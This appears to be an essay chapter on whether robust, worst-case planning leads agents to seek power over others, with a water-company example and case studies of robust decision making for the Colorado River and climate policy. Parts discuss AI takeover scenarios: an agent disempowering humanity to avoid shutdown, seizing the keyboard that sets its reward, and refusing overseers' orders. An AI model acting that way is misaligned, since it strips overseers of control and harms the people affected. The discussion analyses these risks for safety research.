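The theorems on option-seeking describe one agent's choices and don't cover how those choices affect others. An agent could keep its options open without limiting anybody, or it could do so by controlling people whose behaviour it finds hard to predict. Robust planners seek power in a worrying sense only if hedging tends to lead them to control others.

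In a hypothetical example, a water company needs 100 units of water a day from a river that carries 200 in the dry season. Farms and a town upstream usually take 60, but their pumps could take 140, which would leave the company 40 short.

### When other people are the uncertainty

A planner who judges plans by their worst case has to prepare for the other users taking 140 units a day, however unlikely that is. The company could build a reservoir of 3,600 units to supply the missing 40 a day through a 90-day dry season. Or it could buy the sluices upstream and hold the other users to 100 units a day. Either plan guarantees the company its 100. Under maximin, the two plans therefore differ only in cost, and the company will buy the sluices if they are cheaper, because the farmers' freedom to use the river isn't part of its calculation.

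Worst-case planning also raises the most the company will pay for protection, as it did with the town's wide foundations. If the upstream users take 140 in one dry season out of twenty, causing a shortage that costs the company 100, an expected-value maximiser will pay up to 5 a year to prevent it, while a worst-case planner will pay up to 100.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) remark in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a cautious learning agent appears to believe there is an adversary in its environment. Choosing the plan with the best worst case is the same calculation as planning against an opponent who wants the planner to do as badly as possible. A company that plans this way prepares for the farmers as it would for an enemy, even if they have no wish to harm it.

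How far this goes depends on what the planner treats as possible. If the company and the farmers signed an enforceable agreement to limit upstream use to 100, the worst case would disappear and the company would need neither the reservoir nor the sluices. Without an agreement, the farmers can reason the same way. If the company owned the sluices, the farmers' worst case would be that it closed them, so they have a reason to buy the sluices first. Each side's precaution makes the other's worst case worse, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

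In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that human supervisors' power to override a machine is also a constant source of uncertainty for a machine that is sure of its goal, but that one unsure of its goal prefers, under certain conditions, to defer to its supervisors.

### The attraction of near-absolute power

Tarsney extends his point about absolute power to power that falls just short of it. Expected utility changes smoothly as an agent's options change, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive as absolute power. He concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

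The exceptions may cover many agents. Suppose an agent values its favourite outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. A failed bid for power is worth 0, and a successful one gives the agent a 0.98 chance of its favourite outcome. If its prospects without a bid are worth 0.9, it will try only if its chance of success is above about 92%. If they are worth 0.2, it needs only a little over 20%. An agent that finds most outcomes tolerable is usually closer to the first case. An agent that values only one outcome in a million has almost nothing to lose, because it is very unlikely to get that outcome without a bid.

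Tarsney also limits the claim to agents with a good chance of success. In a world of many powerful parties, much like the present one, nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. He thinks knowing that power is useful may then be little help in predicting what an agent will do. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether any single agent could get far enough ahead of the others to have a good chance of success, a question about technology and politics that decision theory can't settle.

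An agent that uses a robust rule may choose differently. A worst-case planner compares the worst case of bidding for power with the worst case of carrying on without a bid, and picks the better of the two. In the table, a successful bid is worth 1 and a failed one 0. One agent uses the midpoint of each range and the other uses the lowest value.

| Value of carrying on | Chance that a bid succeeds | Agent using midpoints | Agent using worst cases |
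|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Carries on | Bids for power |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.95 | Bids for power | Carries on |

In the top row, the agent's prospects might vary so widely because they depend on what other people decide to do with it. The cautious agent bids for power, even though the bid will probably fail, because it fears being at other people's mercy more than it fears failing. In the bottom row, the agent can count on reasonable treatment, so bidding for power is the riskier choice. People who want a cautious agent to leave them in charge therefore have a reason to treat it predictably.

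### Whether one agent's power reduces another's

An agent can gain options without taking any from other people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the others would defer. Each could bring about any outcome, so in Tarsney's sense each has absolute power over the order, without reducing anyone else's.

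This kind of power is fragile, because two friends who insisted on different toppings could not both have their way. Tarsney accepts that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. An agent can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it, so an agent that seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves it to future work to identify when most goals would favour doing so.

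Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends without sacrifice, an agent's power depends on what those ends are, and there is no reason to assume that a machine's power and humanity's are zero-sum. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and a village that wants to fish have compatible goals, but they could still compete for land or electricity if these are scarce.

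In the water company example, whether a hedge leaves others short depends on the kind of hedge. In the worst dry season, the company and the upstream farmers together want 240 units a day from a river that carries 200. Buying the sluices does not increase the supply, so the farmers go short instead of the company. The reservoir adds 40 units a day, which is enough for everyone. In winter, 100 units a day go unused, so the company can fill the reservoir in 36 days without taking water that others want. Filling it in the dry season would take water from the farmers just when they needed it.

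Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would help an agent keep its options open. Other people force decisions on an agent, so a future without them may contain fewer choices. Even if that future were more predictable, the attempt to bring it about might not be, because its success would depend on how people responded. He adds that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to choose it.

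These arguments are stronger against eliminating people than against controlling them. An agent that controlled everyone would still have other people around and would not have to worry as much about how they responded. But control has a drawback under deep uncertainty. If the water company buys its second supplier and runs it with the same engineers and forecasts, both are likely to fail in the same drought. An independent supplier may have prepared for a future that the company never imagined. A planner that doubts its own models therefore has some reason to leave other people free to act on theirs.

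### How much power an agent would seek

Even when power is rivalrous, an agent may want only a little of it, and Thorstad says a case for catastrophe needs an agent that wants far more. Most people want some money, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer would take power at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over the human race. That is partly because people expect to fail, but most of them also find the idea unappealing.

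Thorstad considers two arguments that a preference for options leads to catastrophe. The first is that an agent might need to take as many resources as possible, both to widen its own options and to stop people from closing them. He replies that people also value keeping their options open, and sometimes make sacrifices to do so, but do not usually cause disasters for that purpose. The second is that having options is simply having power. But in that sense an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and the goal might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

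Similarly, an agent that wants to avoid shutdown has a reason to disempower humanity only if it thinks nothing less would keep it running.

Having the wrong goals is not enough to cause a catastrophe either. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would not be dangerous. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a much worse error, in which the agent either gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people or values something else so highly that the possible gains outweigh that harm.

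He doubts that developers will build such systems, partly because language models seem to understand that goals have limits. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model's account of what it would do may not match what it does. He also acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by saying so.

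The distinction between wanting some power and wanting a catastrophic amount doesn't depend on such evidence. Reserves illustrate the distinction well because a need for them can be fully met. With 3,600 units in its reservoir, the company can survive the worst 90-day season it has planned for. If it decides to prepare for 120 days, it needs 4,800. Storage beyond that doesn't help it meet the requirement, so a company that only wants to meet the requirement will stop building, although a robust satisficer would continue, as it did with the sea wall.

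An agent may never have enough if the amount it needs depends on what a rival has. Suppose the company has no reservoir and plans to buy emergency water at auction. It then needs more money than the competing bidders, so it needs more whenever they save more. Military planners face a similar problem when they measure their forces against an opponent's. Whether a hedger stops acquiring resources therefore depends partly on its decision rule and partly on whether the amount it needs rises with what its rivals have.

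### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that becomes less likely to disrupt the world as it becomes more cautious. It is an idealised learner, which tries to collect as much reward as possible and has a mentor, who could be a human or a program already known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

1. It holds many models of how the world works, each with a weight that represents how strongly it believes the model, and updates the weights as evidence arrives.
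2. It takes the models with the largest weights, one by one, until their combined weight exceeds a set share of its belief, called beta.
3. For each plan, it calculates the expected reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It then decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this whenever its worst-case figure is zero.

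The third step is maximin applied to expected rewards, with beta setting how many models count.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. It can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

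Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event that one could recognise from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The probability that the agent never brings about that event for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least:

1 − (1 − beta) / w

w is the agent's initial weight on a pessimistic model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Since the two models make the same predictions until then, no evidence from before the event can lower the pessimistic model's weight relative to the true one's. If beta is high enough, the pessimistic model stays in the set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any plan with a positive worst case, or asks the mentor if there isn't one. With high probability,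 causing such an event is also useless as a means to any other end.

If one of these events is people losing control of their river or their government, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if its designers never thought of it. Worst-case reasoning therefore need not drive an agent towards control.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those the agent considers.
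- For every event it covers, the agent also considers the model in which the reward then drops to zero for ever. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory.
- The rewards the agent really receives never fall below some small positive amount, so a reward of zero is worse than anything it will experience.
- Beta is high enough for the event in question.

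The last assumption is demanding. If w is 0.001, a beta of 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number. The designers need a beta of 0.99999 to be 99% sure of avoiding the event. Letting the mentor act for a long time first helps, because it raises the weights of both the true model and its pessimistic counterpart. The designers don't have to describe the event, but they do have to guess how much weight the agent gives to the pessimistic model.

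Extreme caution has drawbacks too. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which a learner that always assumed the worst did more harm than good. Their own agent would also be reluctant to cause good events that had never happened, such as the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor caused them first. The theorem does not prevent the agent from repeating something the mentor has done, such as closing the sluices on the farmers, because that would not set a precedent. The agent also cannot be built in full, because its calculations are feasible only when its set of models is very simple.

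Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose someone types in the reward at a keyboard. The agent might consider one model in which the reward is whatever number is entered, and another in which it reflects how satisfied the operators really are. An ordinary learner would gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right, and keeping it might require controlling a lot of infrastructure. A pessimist that took both models seriously would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would displease the operators, which means low reward under the second model. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and say they have not settled the matter.

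### A choice between a familiar act and a new one

A small example shows the effect of the pessimism. An agent has two models, weighted 0.92 and 0.08, and must choose between a familiar act and a new one.

| | Model 1 (weight 0.92) | Model 2 (weight 0.08) | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar act | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New act | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.1 |

An expected-utility agent takes the new act. A pessimist with a beta of 0.95 declines it, because model 1 covers only 0.92 of its belief, so it must include model 2 and compare 0.1 with 0.6. A pessimist using the same rule with a beta of 0.9 accepts the new act, because model 1 alone is enough and it can ignore model 2.

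Now suppose the familiar act yields only 0.05 under model 2. Its worst case falls from 0.6 to 0.05, below the new act's 0.1, so the pessimist with a beta of 0.95 takes the new act. Caution restrains the agent only when the new act's worst case is the lower one. A cautious agent would therefore take over the sluices if the familiar act left it dependent on neighbours who might cut off its water.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither model predicts that the reward will be zero forever after the new act. Suppose the agent adds a model that does predict this but is identical to model 1 until someone takes the new act, and gives it a weight of 0.03 taken from model 1. With a beta of 0.95, the agent still takes the new act, because models 1 and 2 have a combined weight of 0.97 and the agent leaves out the added model. With a beta of 0.98, it includes all three. The new act's worst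 case is then 0, so the agent keeps to the familiar act, whose worst case is only 0.05.

Asking the mentor is another safeguard. In the two-model example with a beta of 0.95, suppose the agent is sure the mentor would choose the familiar act, and the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, a range that Cohen and Hutter suggest. When the familiar act yields 0.6 under both models, the agent never asks, because it plans to do the same thing itself. When the familiar act yields 0.05 under model 2, the agent's worst-case figure is 0.1. If it draws model 1, it expects the mentor to get 0.6, so it asks whenever the margin is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. If it draws model 2, it never asks. Overall, it asks 23% of the time, so a bleaker worst case makes the agent more likely to seek advice, although it still usually acts alone.

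The theorem depends on the agent's set of models as well as its worst-case rule. For every new event, the agent considers a model in which that event ruins everything, so the worst case always comes from doing something new. Planners who use robust methods don't usually build their scenarios this way. They are more likely to list the droughts and competitors that threaten them than the harm their own plans might do to others. An agent that copied their practice would be pessimistic, but the theorem's protection would not apply to it.

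### Telling a hedge from a bid for control

Four questions follow from these arguments. They are not an established standard, but they help to separate a hedge from an attempt to control other people:

1. Does it leave other people with fewer options?
2. Can someone reverse it?
3. Does the agent stop once it has met a requirement?
4. Would the agent give it up if someone entitled to do so told it to?

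The table applies them to four things the water company might acquire. The second supplier has a contract to provide 40 units a day, and the cash reserve is £1.8 million, enough to buy 3,600 units of emergency water at £500 each.

| | Fewer options for others? | Reversible? | Stops at a requirement? | Would the company give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare reservoir | For people in the flooded valley, but not for other users if it fills in winter | Partly, since the company can release the water but not restore the valley | Yes, at 3,600 units | Probably, if a regulator can order it to release water |
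| Second supplier | No, unless the contract is exclusive | Yes, when the contract ends | Yes, at 40 units a day | Yes |
| Cash reserve | Not until the company spends it | Yes | Only if the company sets a limit | Yes, if it still has the money |
| Control of the river upstream | Yes, for every farm and the town | On paper, but farms that close may not reopen | No, since it needs 100 units a day and controls 200 | Doubtful, if the people giving the order depend on its water |

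The second supplier comes out best and control of the river worst. The cash reserve is harder to judge. It harms nobody while it sits in the bank, but it is the most flexible of the four, and the company could use it to buy the sluices. To know whether the company is hedging, one therefore has to ask what it will do with the money as well as how much it has.

Control of the river can also take milder forms. The company could pay the farmers for the right to limit their pumping to 100 units a day in very dry years. The farmers would lose some options, but they would have agreed to the limit, and it would end with the drought. A river authority in which the farmers had votes might control the sluices indefinitely but still give them up if a court ordered it to.

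Hedges that are harmless individually can cause harm together. A company that signed a contract with every spare supplier in the region would leave other towns without a backup supplier in a drought, even if no single contract was exclusive. It therefore makes sense to apply the questions to everything an agent holds as well as to each new acquisition.

Whether an agent would give something up when told to is the hardest question to answer in advance. A water company that intended to refuse would have every reason to promise that it would comply. A regulator can learn more by ordering a small release in an ordinary year, and seeing whether the water arrives, than from any such promise. The pessimistic agent offers some reassurance, because refusing an order for the first time would be unprecedented. An agent with a high enough beta would probably not do it if the order and the refusal both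 show up in its record. But the agent decides when to ask its mentor, and nothing in its design lets the mentor step in uninvited.

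## Computer simulations that compare robust plans with optimised ones

The water company's choice between a reservoir and the sluices is small enough to work out by hand, but planners for a whole river basin or the world's climate have to run their plans through computer models, often thousands of times. The results help to test the claim that robust rules favour hedges, redundancy and broad capacity, because researchers can see what the winning plans contain and how much they cost in futures where nobody needed them.

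### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making came out of a dispute at RAND over models of combat and social behaviour that nobody could check against reality. Sceptics judged simulations of the 1982 Falklands War by how accurately they could predict the odds of each outcome. Robert Lempert, who wrote the chapter on robust decision making in the handbook edited by Marchau and colleagues, thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to send. In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, distinguished between using models to combine the known facts into a substitute for the real system and using them only to work out the consequences of different sets of assumptions. Robust decision making uses models in the second way.

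In the usual kind of analysis, the participants first agree on the odds and then rank the plans. Here they start with a plan, look for the futures that break it, and try to agree on a better plan even if they still disagree about the odds. Lempert divides the work into five steps:

1. Frame the decision. The participants list their objectives, the actions they could take and the things they are uncertain about, and the analysts choose a model that connects them.
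2. Run the candidate plans through many simulated futures. A plan may come from public debate, from an agency's existing programme or from an optimiser that works on a single forecast.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each plan misses its goals.
4. Compare what each plan gives up, such as reliability for cost, and work out how likely the bad conditions would have to be before one plan overtook another.
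5. Revise the plans, usually by adding warning signs to watch for and actions to take if they appear, and run the simulations again.

Lempert describes this as a collaboration in which people propose plans and computers search for cases where those plans fail. The steps are rarely done just once in order, because the failures found in the third step often lead people to change the goals or options they listed in the first.

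### How scenario discovery finds a plan's weak spots

The third step, scenario discovery, turns thousands of results into a description that a committee can use. The usual tool is an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) explains the algorithm and applies it to a plan for reducing stress in Copenhagen by planting more greenery.

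Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The algorithm starts with a box containing all of them, so 20% of the futures in the box are failures. It then tries removing a thin slice from each side of the box. Removing the 100 wettest futures takes out 2 failures and leaves 198 in 900, or 22%. Removing the 100 futures with the lowest demand takes out 10 failures and leaves 190 in 900, or 21%. The algorithm drops the wettest futures because that leaves a higher share of failures, then repeats the comparison on the smaller box.

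After many rounds, the box might contain only futures with a river flow below one figure and a demand above another. If it holds 180 futures and the plan fails in 150 of them, its density is 83% (150/180) and its coverage is 75% (150 of the plan's 200 failures). Further shaving might leave 100 futures with 95 failures, which raises the density to 95% but cuts the coverage to under half, so somebody has to choose where to stop. Analysts also want few conditions, because people can't easily plan around a scenario with nine. To find a second weak spot, they set aside the futures already in the box and repeat the process on the rest.

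An alternative algorithm, which sorts the futures with a branching tree of yes-or-no questions, often scores better on density and coverage. But its trees tend to have too many branches to interpret, and Torres Lahoz and colleagues report that policy analysts have generally found the box method more useful.

The edges of a box are only as reliable as the sample behind them. Torres Lahoz and colleagues pass on a rough test, which takes the number of runs n and the number of uncertain inputs k:

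J = n^(1/k)

J is roughly how many values of each input the runs could cover if they tested every combination, and the suggested minimum is between 1.5 and 3. With 1,000 runs, J is about 4 for five inputs but only 1.26 for 30. Raising it to 1.5 for 30 inputs would take about 190,000 runs. Torres Lahoz and colleagues therefore propose concentrating additional runs in and around the box already found instead of spreading them evenly.

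### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year among seven American states, and a 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's big dams, began studying whether the river could meet these and other needs in the coming decades. They used robust decision making, which RAND had tested in a pilot study for the bureau. The handbook edited by Marchau and colleagues describes the work and a follow-up that Evan Bloom completed at RAND in 2015.

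The analysts assembled 23,508 futures by combining six forecasts of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs with almost 2,000 sequences of river flow, some drawn from historical records, some from evidence of ancient climates and some from climate models. For each future, the bureau's model simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. The analysts concentrated on two goals. The upstream states had to let through an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years, and Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

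Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead, which supplies the downstream states, tended to fail when the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. Flows this low already appear in the historical record, so the danger doesn't depend on climate models. The compact and the treaty together allocate 16.5 million acre-feet a year, more than the river would carry under these conditions.

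The participants then assembled four portfolios from up to 40 possible measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse, and conservation in cities and on farms. One portfolio put reliability first and another put the environment first. The third contained every measure in either of these, and the fourth only the measures in both. In the simulations, an imaginary basin manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the last five years of river flow. Whenever these fell below set values, the manager started the next most cost-effective measure in the portfolio, rather than following a fixed building programme.

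In futures where the water supply declined, Lake Mead fell too low in the fewest years under the broadest portfolio and the reliability portfolio, which cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year by 2060. The environmental portfolio cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. Bloom then varied how readily the manager acted under the broadest portfolio.

| Strategy | Futures in which it missed its goals |
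|---|---|
| Current management, with nothing added | 54% |
| Original triggers | 48% |
| Moderate triggers | 35% |
| Aggressive triggers | 19% |
| Very aggressive triggers | 16% |
| Every measure, whatever happens | 11% |

If the only aim is to miss the goals in as few futures as possible, the best plan is to do everything. In Bloom's comparison of regret, however, doing everything had the most regret when the river ran high, current management had the most when it ran low, and the plans with triggers did tolerably in both. The handbook defines regret here as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet, but under that definition alone a plan could never have regret from too much water, so the comparison must also have counted surplus.

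Bloom found no single best set of triggers, because the choice depends on how much the states fear shortage and waste. He instead turned the results into a schedule. If the river's recent pattern of below-average flows and severe drought broadly continues, the states should have added 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030, through new supply or lower demand. If flows and beliefs by then point to a severe decline, they should go beyond 3.6 million in the following decade. These amounts equal 14% and 24% of the water the compact allocates.

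Bloom also simulated how a planner's beliefs might change. One planner starts with a 50% chance of declining supply, a 25% chance of severely declining supply and a 25% chance of anything better. In a future where the river is in severe decline, the planner has ruled out the better outcomes by 2040 but still isn't sure how bad the decline is. Waiting for certainty would therefore have taken too long, so the triggers have to work on partial evidence. Bloom also found that if a severe decline is about 30% likely, the 40 measures will probably not be enough, and the states will need more drastic ones, such as water markets or different pricing.

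The favoured plans added a varied set of water sources in instalments, each delayed until river conditions justified it and limited to the capacity that the lake's level required. Because the model ranked measures by cost-effectiveness, it treated an acre-foot saved on a farm like one from a desalination plant, although the farm saving may require somebody else to give up water. Participants had a partial safeguard because they drew up the portfolios themselves and could leave out measures they found unacceptable.

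### When measures of robustness disagree

Counting missed goals and minimising regret led to different plans for the Colorado. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, examined 11 such measures to find out when this happens. They break each measure down into three choices:

- what to record in each future, which can be the plan's performance, its regret, or only whether it passes a requirement
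- which futures to count, such as all of them or only the worst
- how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or measuring their spread

Maximin records how well a plan performs and counts only the worst future. Counting missed goals, as Bloom did, records whether a plan meets each goal and averages the results over all the futures. Two measures are likely to rank the plans in the same order if they are calculated in similar ways, or if the same plan does better in nearly every future they count. They are likely to disagree if they are calculated differently and the ranking of the plans changes from one future to another, as it does for the town's three sea walls. McPhail and colleagues tested this explanation on the water supply of southern Adelaide, the management of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine, and report that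 the results confirmed it.

Earlier comparisons fit the same pattern. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman, Reed and colleagues compared two measures of regret with two that check whether a plan meets a requirement. Switching measures could significantly change which plan was chosen, but the two regret measures tended to agree. Giuliani and Castelletti compared five classical rules on Lake Como, including maximin, minimax regret and equal odds. They concluded that the system can seem to perform worse than it does if the rule doesn't match the operator's attitude to risk.

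The measures don't always conflict. McPhail and colleagues mention a 2007 study in which Lempert and Myles Collins compared maximising expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based version of robust decision making, and found that all three gave similar results. This is to be expected if some plan ranks near the top in most futures. In such cases the choice between robust and optimised planning matters little, and one can't infer much about a planner's rule from the plan it picks.

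Measures of spread need particular care because they reward a plan for performing about equally well in every future, even if it performs badly. Among the town's plans, they favour the large wall, whose payoffs run only from 50 to 70, but a plan with a payoff of zero in every future would have no spread and would rank higher. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures on a plan for Europe's energy transition and recommends treating a plan's average and its spread as two separate objectives, to show how much performance is lost with each reduction in spread.

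McPhail and colleagues advise choosing the robustness measure to suit the decision. A city that must not run out of water should check whether supply meets demand, while a city worried about building plants it will never use should look at regret over cost. The first measure doesn't count waste, so the choice of measure partly determines, before the simulations begin, how much spare capacity the city will acquire.

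Some analysts optimise plans for one expected future and only then test how robust they are, while others look for robustness from the start. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three methods that differ in this way on a standard test problem about pollution in a lake, and found that methods that gave robustness a larger role in the search produced more robust plans. A planner who only tests plans already optimised for one future may therefore miss a more robust one.

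### Climate simulations that favour acting early

In an early use of robust decision making, published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments should cut greenhouse gases with a carbon tax alone or add subsidies for clean technology. In their model, simulated producers choose between energy technologies and learn about them from one another, and costs may or may not fall as more producers adopt a technology. As Lempert recounts in the handbook, the model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers selected 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

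Both instruments had rules for changing them. The tax would rise at a fixed rate but fall back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end once the technology had won a certain share of the market or had clearly failed to. The tax alone did best when new technologies spread easily and climate damage was low. The combination did best in almost all other cases, by a wide margin, and was only slightly worse where the tax did best, which made it the robust choice. It encouraged a wider range of energy technologies early on and stopped subsidising those that failed.

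By the rough test above, 1,611 runs are far too few to cover 30 inputs, and Robalino and Lempert based their conclusion on only six of those inputs. To address this, they used an algorithm to search the other inputs for a future that would overturn the result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

In a later study, Edmundo Molina-Perez ran seven mixes of carbon taxes and subsidies, some coordinated between rich and poor countries, through 3,600 futures. The mix with the least regret differed from one group of futures to another. Where poorer countries were slow to take up clean technology, usually no mix met the climate target at an acceptable cost. He set the cost limit at 10%, a figure the handbook calls arbitrary.

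Rennels, Errickson and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). Economists estimate how fast to cut emissions with models that join a forecast of population and growth, a climate model, an estimate of the cost of cutting emissions, and an estimate of the damage from warming. The researchers combined five published forecasts, two climate models, two cost estimates and five damage estimates into 100 models. They calculated the emissions path that maximises expected welfare in each model, then tested every path in every model, for 10,000 combinations. They then picked the path with the smallest maximum regret.

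That path reaches zero emissions in 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the 100 paths don't reach zero until after 2050, and 30% not until after 2100. A path that maximises average welfare over all the models, treating them as equally likely, reaches zero nearly 30 years later than the robust one. Across all the combinations, expected warming peaks at 2.6°C on average and 5°C in the worst case. With the robust path, the figures are 2.2°C and 2.6°C.

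Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The worst cases mostly come from one of the five damage estimates, in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output only in the year it occurs.

The lopsided regret can't be the whole explanation, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best total for future emissions is 900 in nine models out of ten and 0 in the remaining, severe model. Regret grows with the square of the distance from the best total, and four times as fast in the severe model. Minimax regret then gives a total of 300, which is much stricter than the 623 from averaging over the ten models. But if five of the ten models are severe, averaging gives the stricter total, 180, while minimax regret still gives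 300 because it ignores how many models are severe. A robust rule leads to faster cuts than averaging when the costly futures are rare among the models, as they seem to be in this study.

Rennels and colleagues also report that a milder criterion, the smallest average regret, gives almost the same path until 2050, and they take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the form of regret. This support is weaker than it looks, because the plan with the least average regret is also the plan with the highest average welfare. A plan's average regret is the average of the best welfare attainable in each model, which is the same for every plan, minus the plan's own average welfare. By the study's formulas, then, the path that reaches zero nearly 30 years later should do at least as well on average regret. The two paths probably differ because the researchers chose one from their 100 candidates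 and searched for the other among all possible paths. They also left the slower path out of their ranking by maximum regret, so the exact date of 2050 depends partly on which paths they ranked.

The design avoids the problem in the town example, where adding plan D reversed the ranking under minimax regret. The candidates here already include the best path for each model, so adding another path cannot raise the standard used to measure regret. Adding or removing a model can still change the ranking.

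### Whether robust planning means waiting

The theory of options suggests that a planner who expects to learn more should put off decisions that cannot be undone. This robust plan's rapid emissions cuts may still fit that advice, because emitting carbon is also hard to undo, much as failing to limit fishing may destroy the stock for good. Total emissions largely determine how warm the planet gets, and warming stays near its peak for decades after emissions stop. The models in the study also limit how much carbon dioxide people can remove from the air. All of them rule out net removal before 2050, and half rule it out before 2100. Delaying cuts therefore rules out the cooler outcomes, though cutting early uses money that could have been spent on something else.

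The study does not show which of these losses matters more to a planner who will learn, because each path is fixed from 2020 to 2300 and waiting brings no useful information. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later research. Learning might favour slower cuts if it was likely to reveal cheaper technology, or faster ones if it was likely to reveal severe damage while cutting was still possible. Most of the 100 paths fall rapidly until 2030 and separate only afterwards, so a government could act quickly now and postpone the decision about the later pace. Some of this early similarity may come from the study's limit on how fast emissions can fall.

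The Colorado plans could wait because the states can still act once they see the lake falling. With carbon, much of the warning comes after the emissions that caused it. Robust planning thus led to delay on the Colorado and to early, forceful action on carbon, depending on which mistake was easier to correct.

The climate plan uses resources now to make severe futures less likely, which Assumption-Based Planning calls a shaping action. A planner who follows it ends up with less money in the short run and little spare capacity, which counts against the idea that robust planners always accumulate resources. But the simulation treats the world as a single decision maker that can set the rate of emission cuts for everyone. A real government that wanted the same result would have to persuade or compel many others.

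### What the modeller decides beforehand

The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analysts include, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. Current management of the Colorado missed its goals in 54% of the futures, or about 12,700 of the 23,508. If the analysts had added 5,000 wet futures in which nothing went wrong, the figure would have dropped to 45%, although the river would have been no safer. Adding dry futures would have raised it. The shares are more useful for comparing plans on the same futures than for judging how great the risk is.

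A simulation can also test only the plans that someone has entered. The Colorado analysts had 40 measures, and even all of them together failed in the severe futures. A list that included water markets might have changed which of the smaller measures were worth buying. Lempert mentions a related open question, whether the cycle of testing and revising leads to the same plan wherever it starts or the first framing of the problem decides the result.

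Another limit is that the simulated people always carry out the plan. The imaginary basin manager starts a new project as soon as the lake falls below the trigger, with no delay from lawsuits, elections or budget disputes. Robalino and Lempert did not examine whether later legislatures would keep to the rules for the tax and the subsidy, although their adaptive strategy relied on them. The agent with Ellsberg's urn had the same difficulty with its own plan, but here the plan depends on several governments. A plan with triggers may do well in a simulation because its later steps always happen, while a wall that the town builds at once does not depend on later cooperation.

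These models also leave out the responses of rivals. If a state secured extra water, its neighbours would not try to secure theirs first, and no farmer would resist a conservation programme. The example of the sluices suggests that hedging can lead planners into conflict with other people, but simulations with a single basin manager or a single world planner will not show this, because nobody else in them has plans.

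## What climate, water and defence planners have done

In the simulations, planners always took the next step of an adaptive plan as soon as conditions called for it, but real agencies first have to find money, land and political support. Flood planners on the Thames, in the Netherlands and in New Zealand have worked with adaptive plans for more than a decade, and in 2001 the American defence department began planning without naming specific enemies. What these agencies bought and postponed gives some evidence on whether robust planners accumulate capacity.

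### Drawing a map of measures

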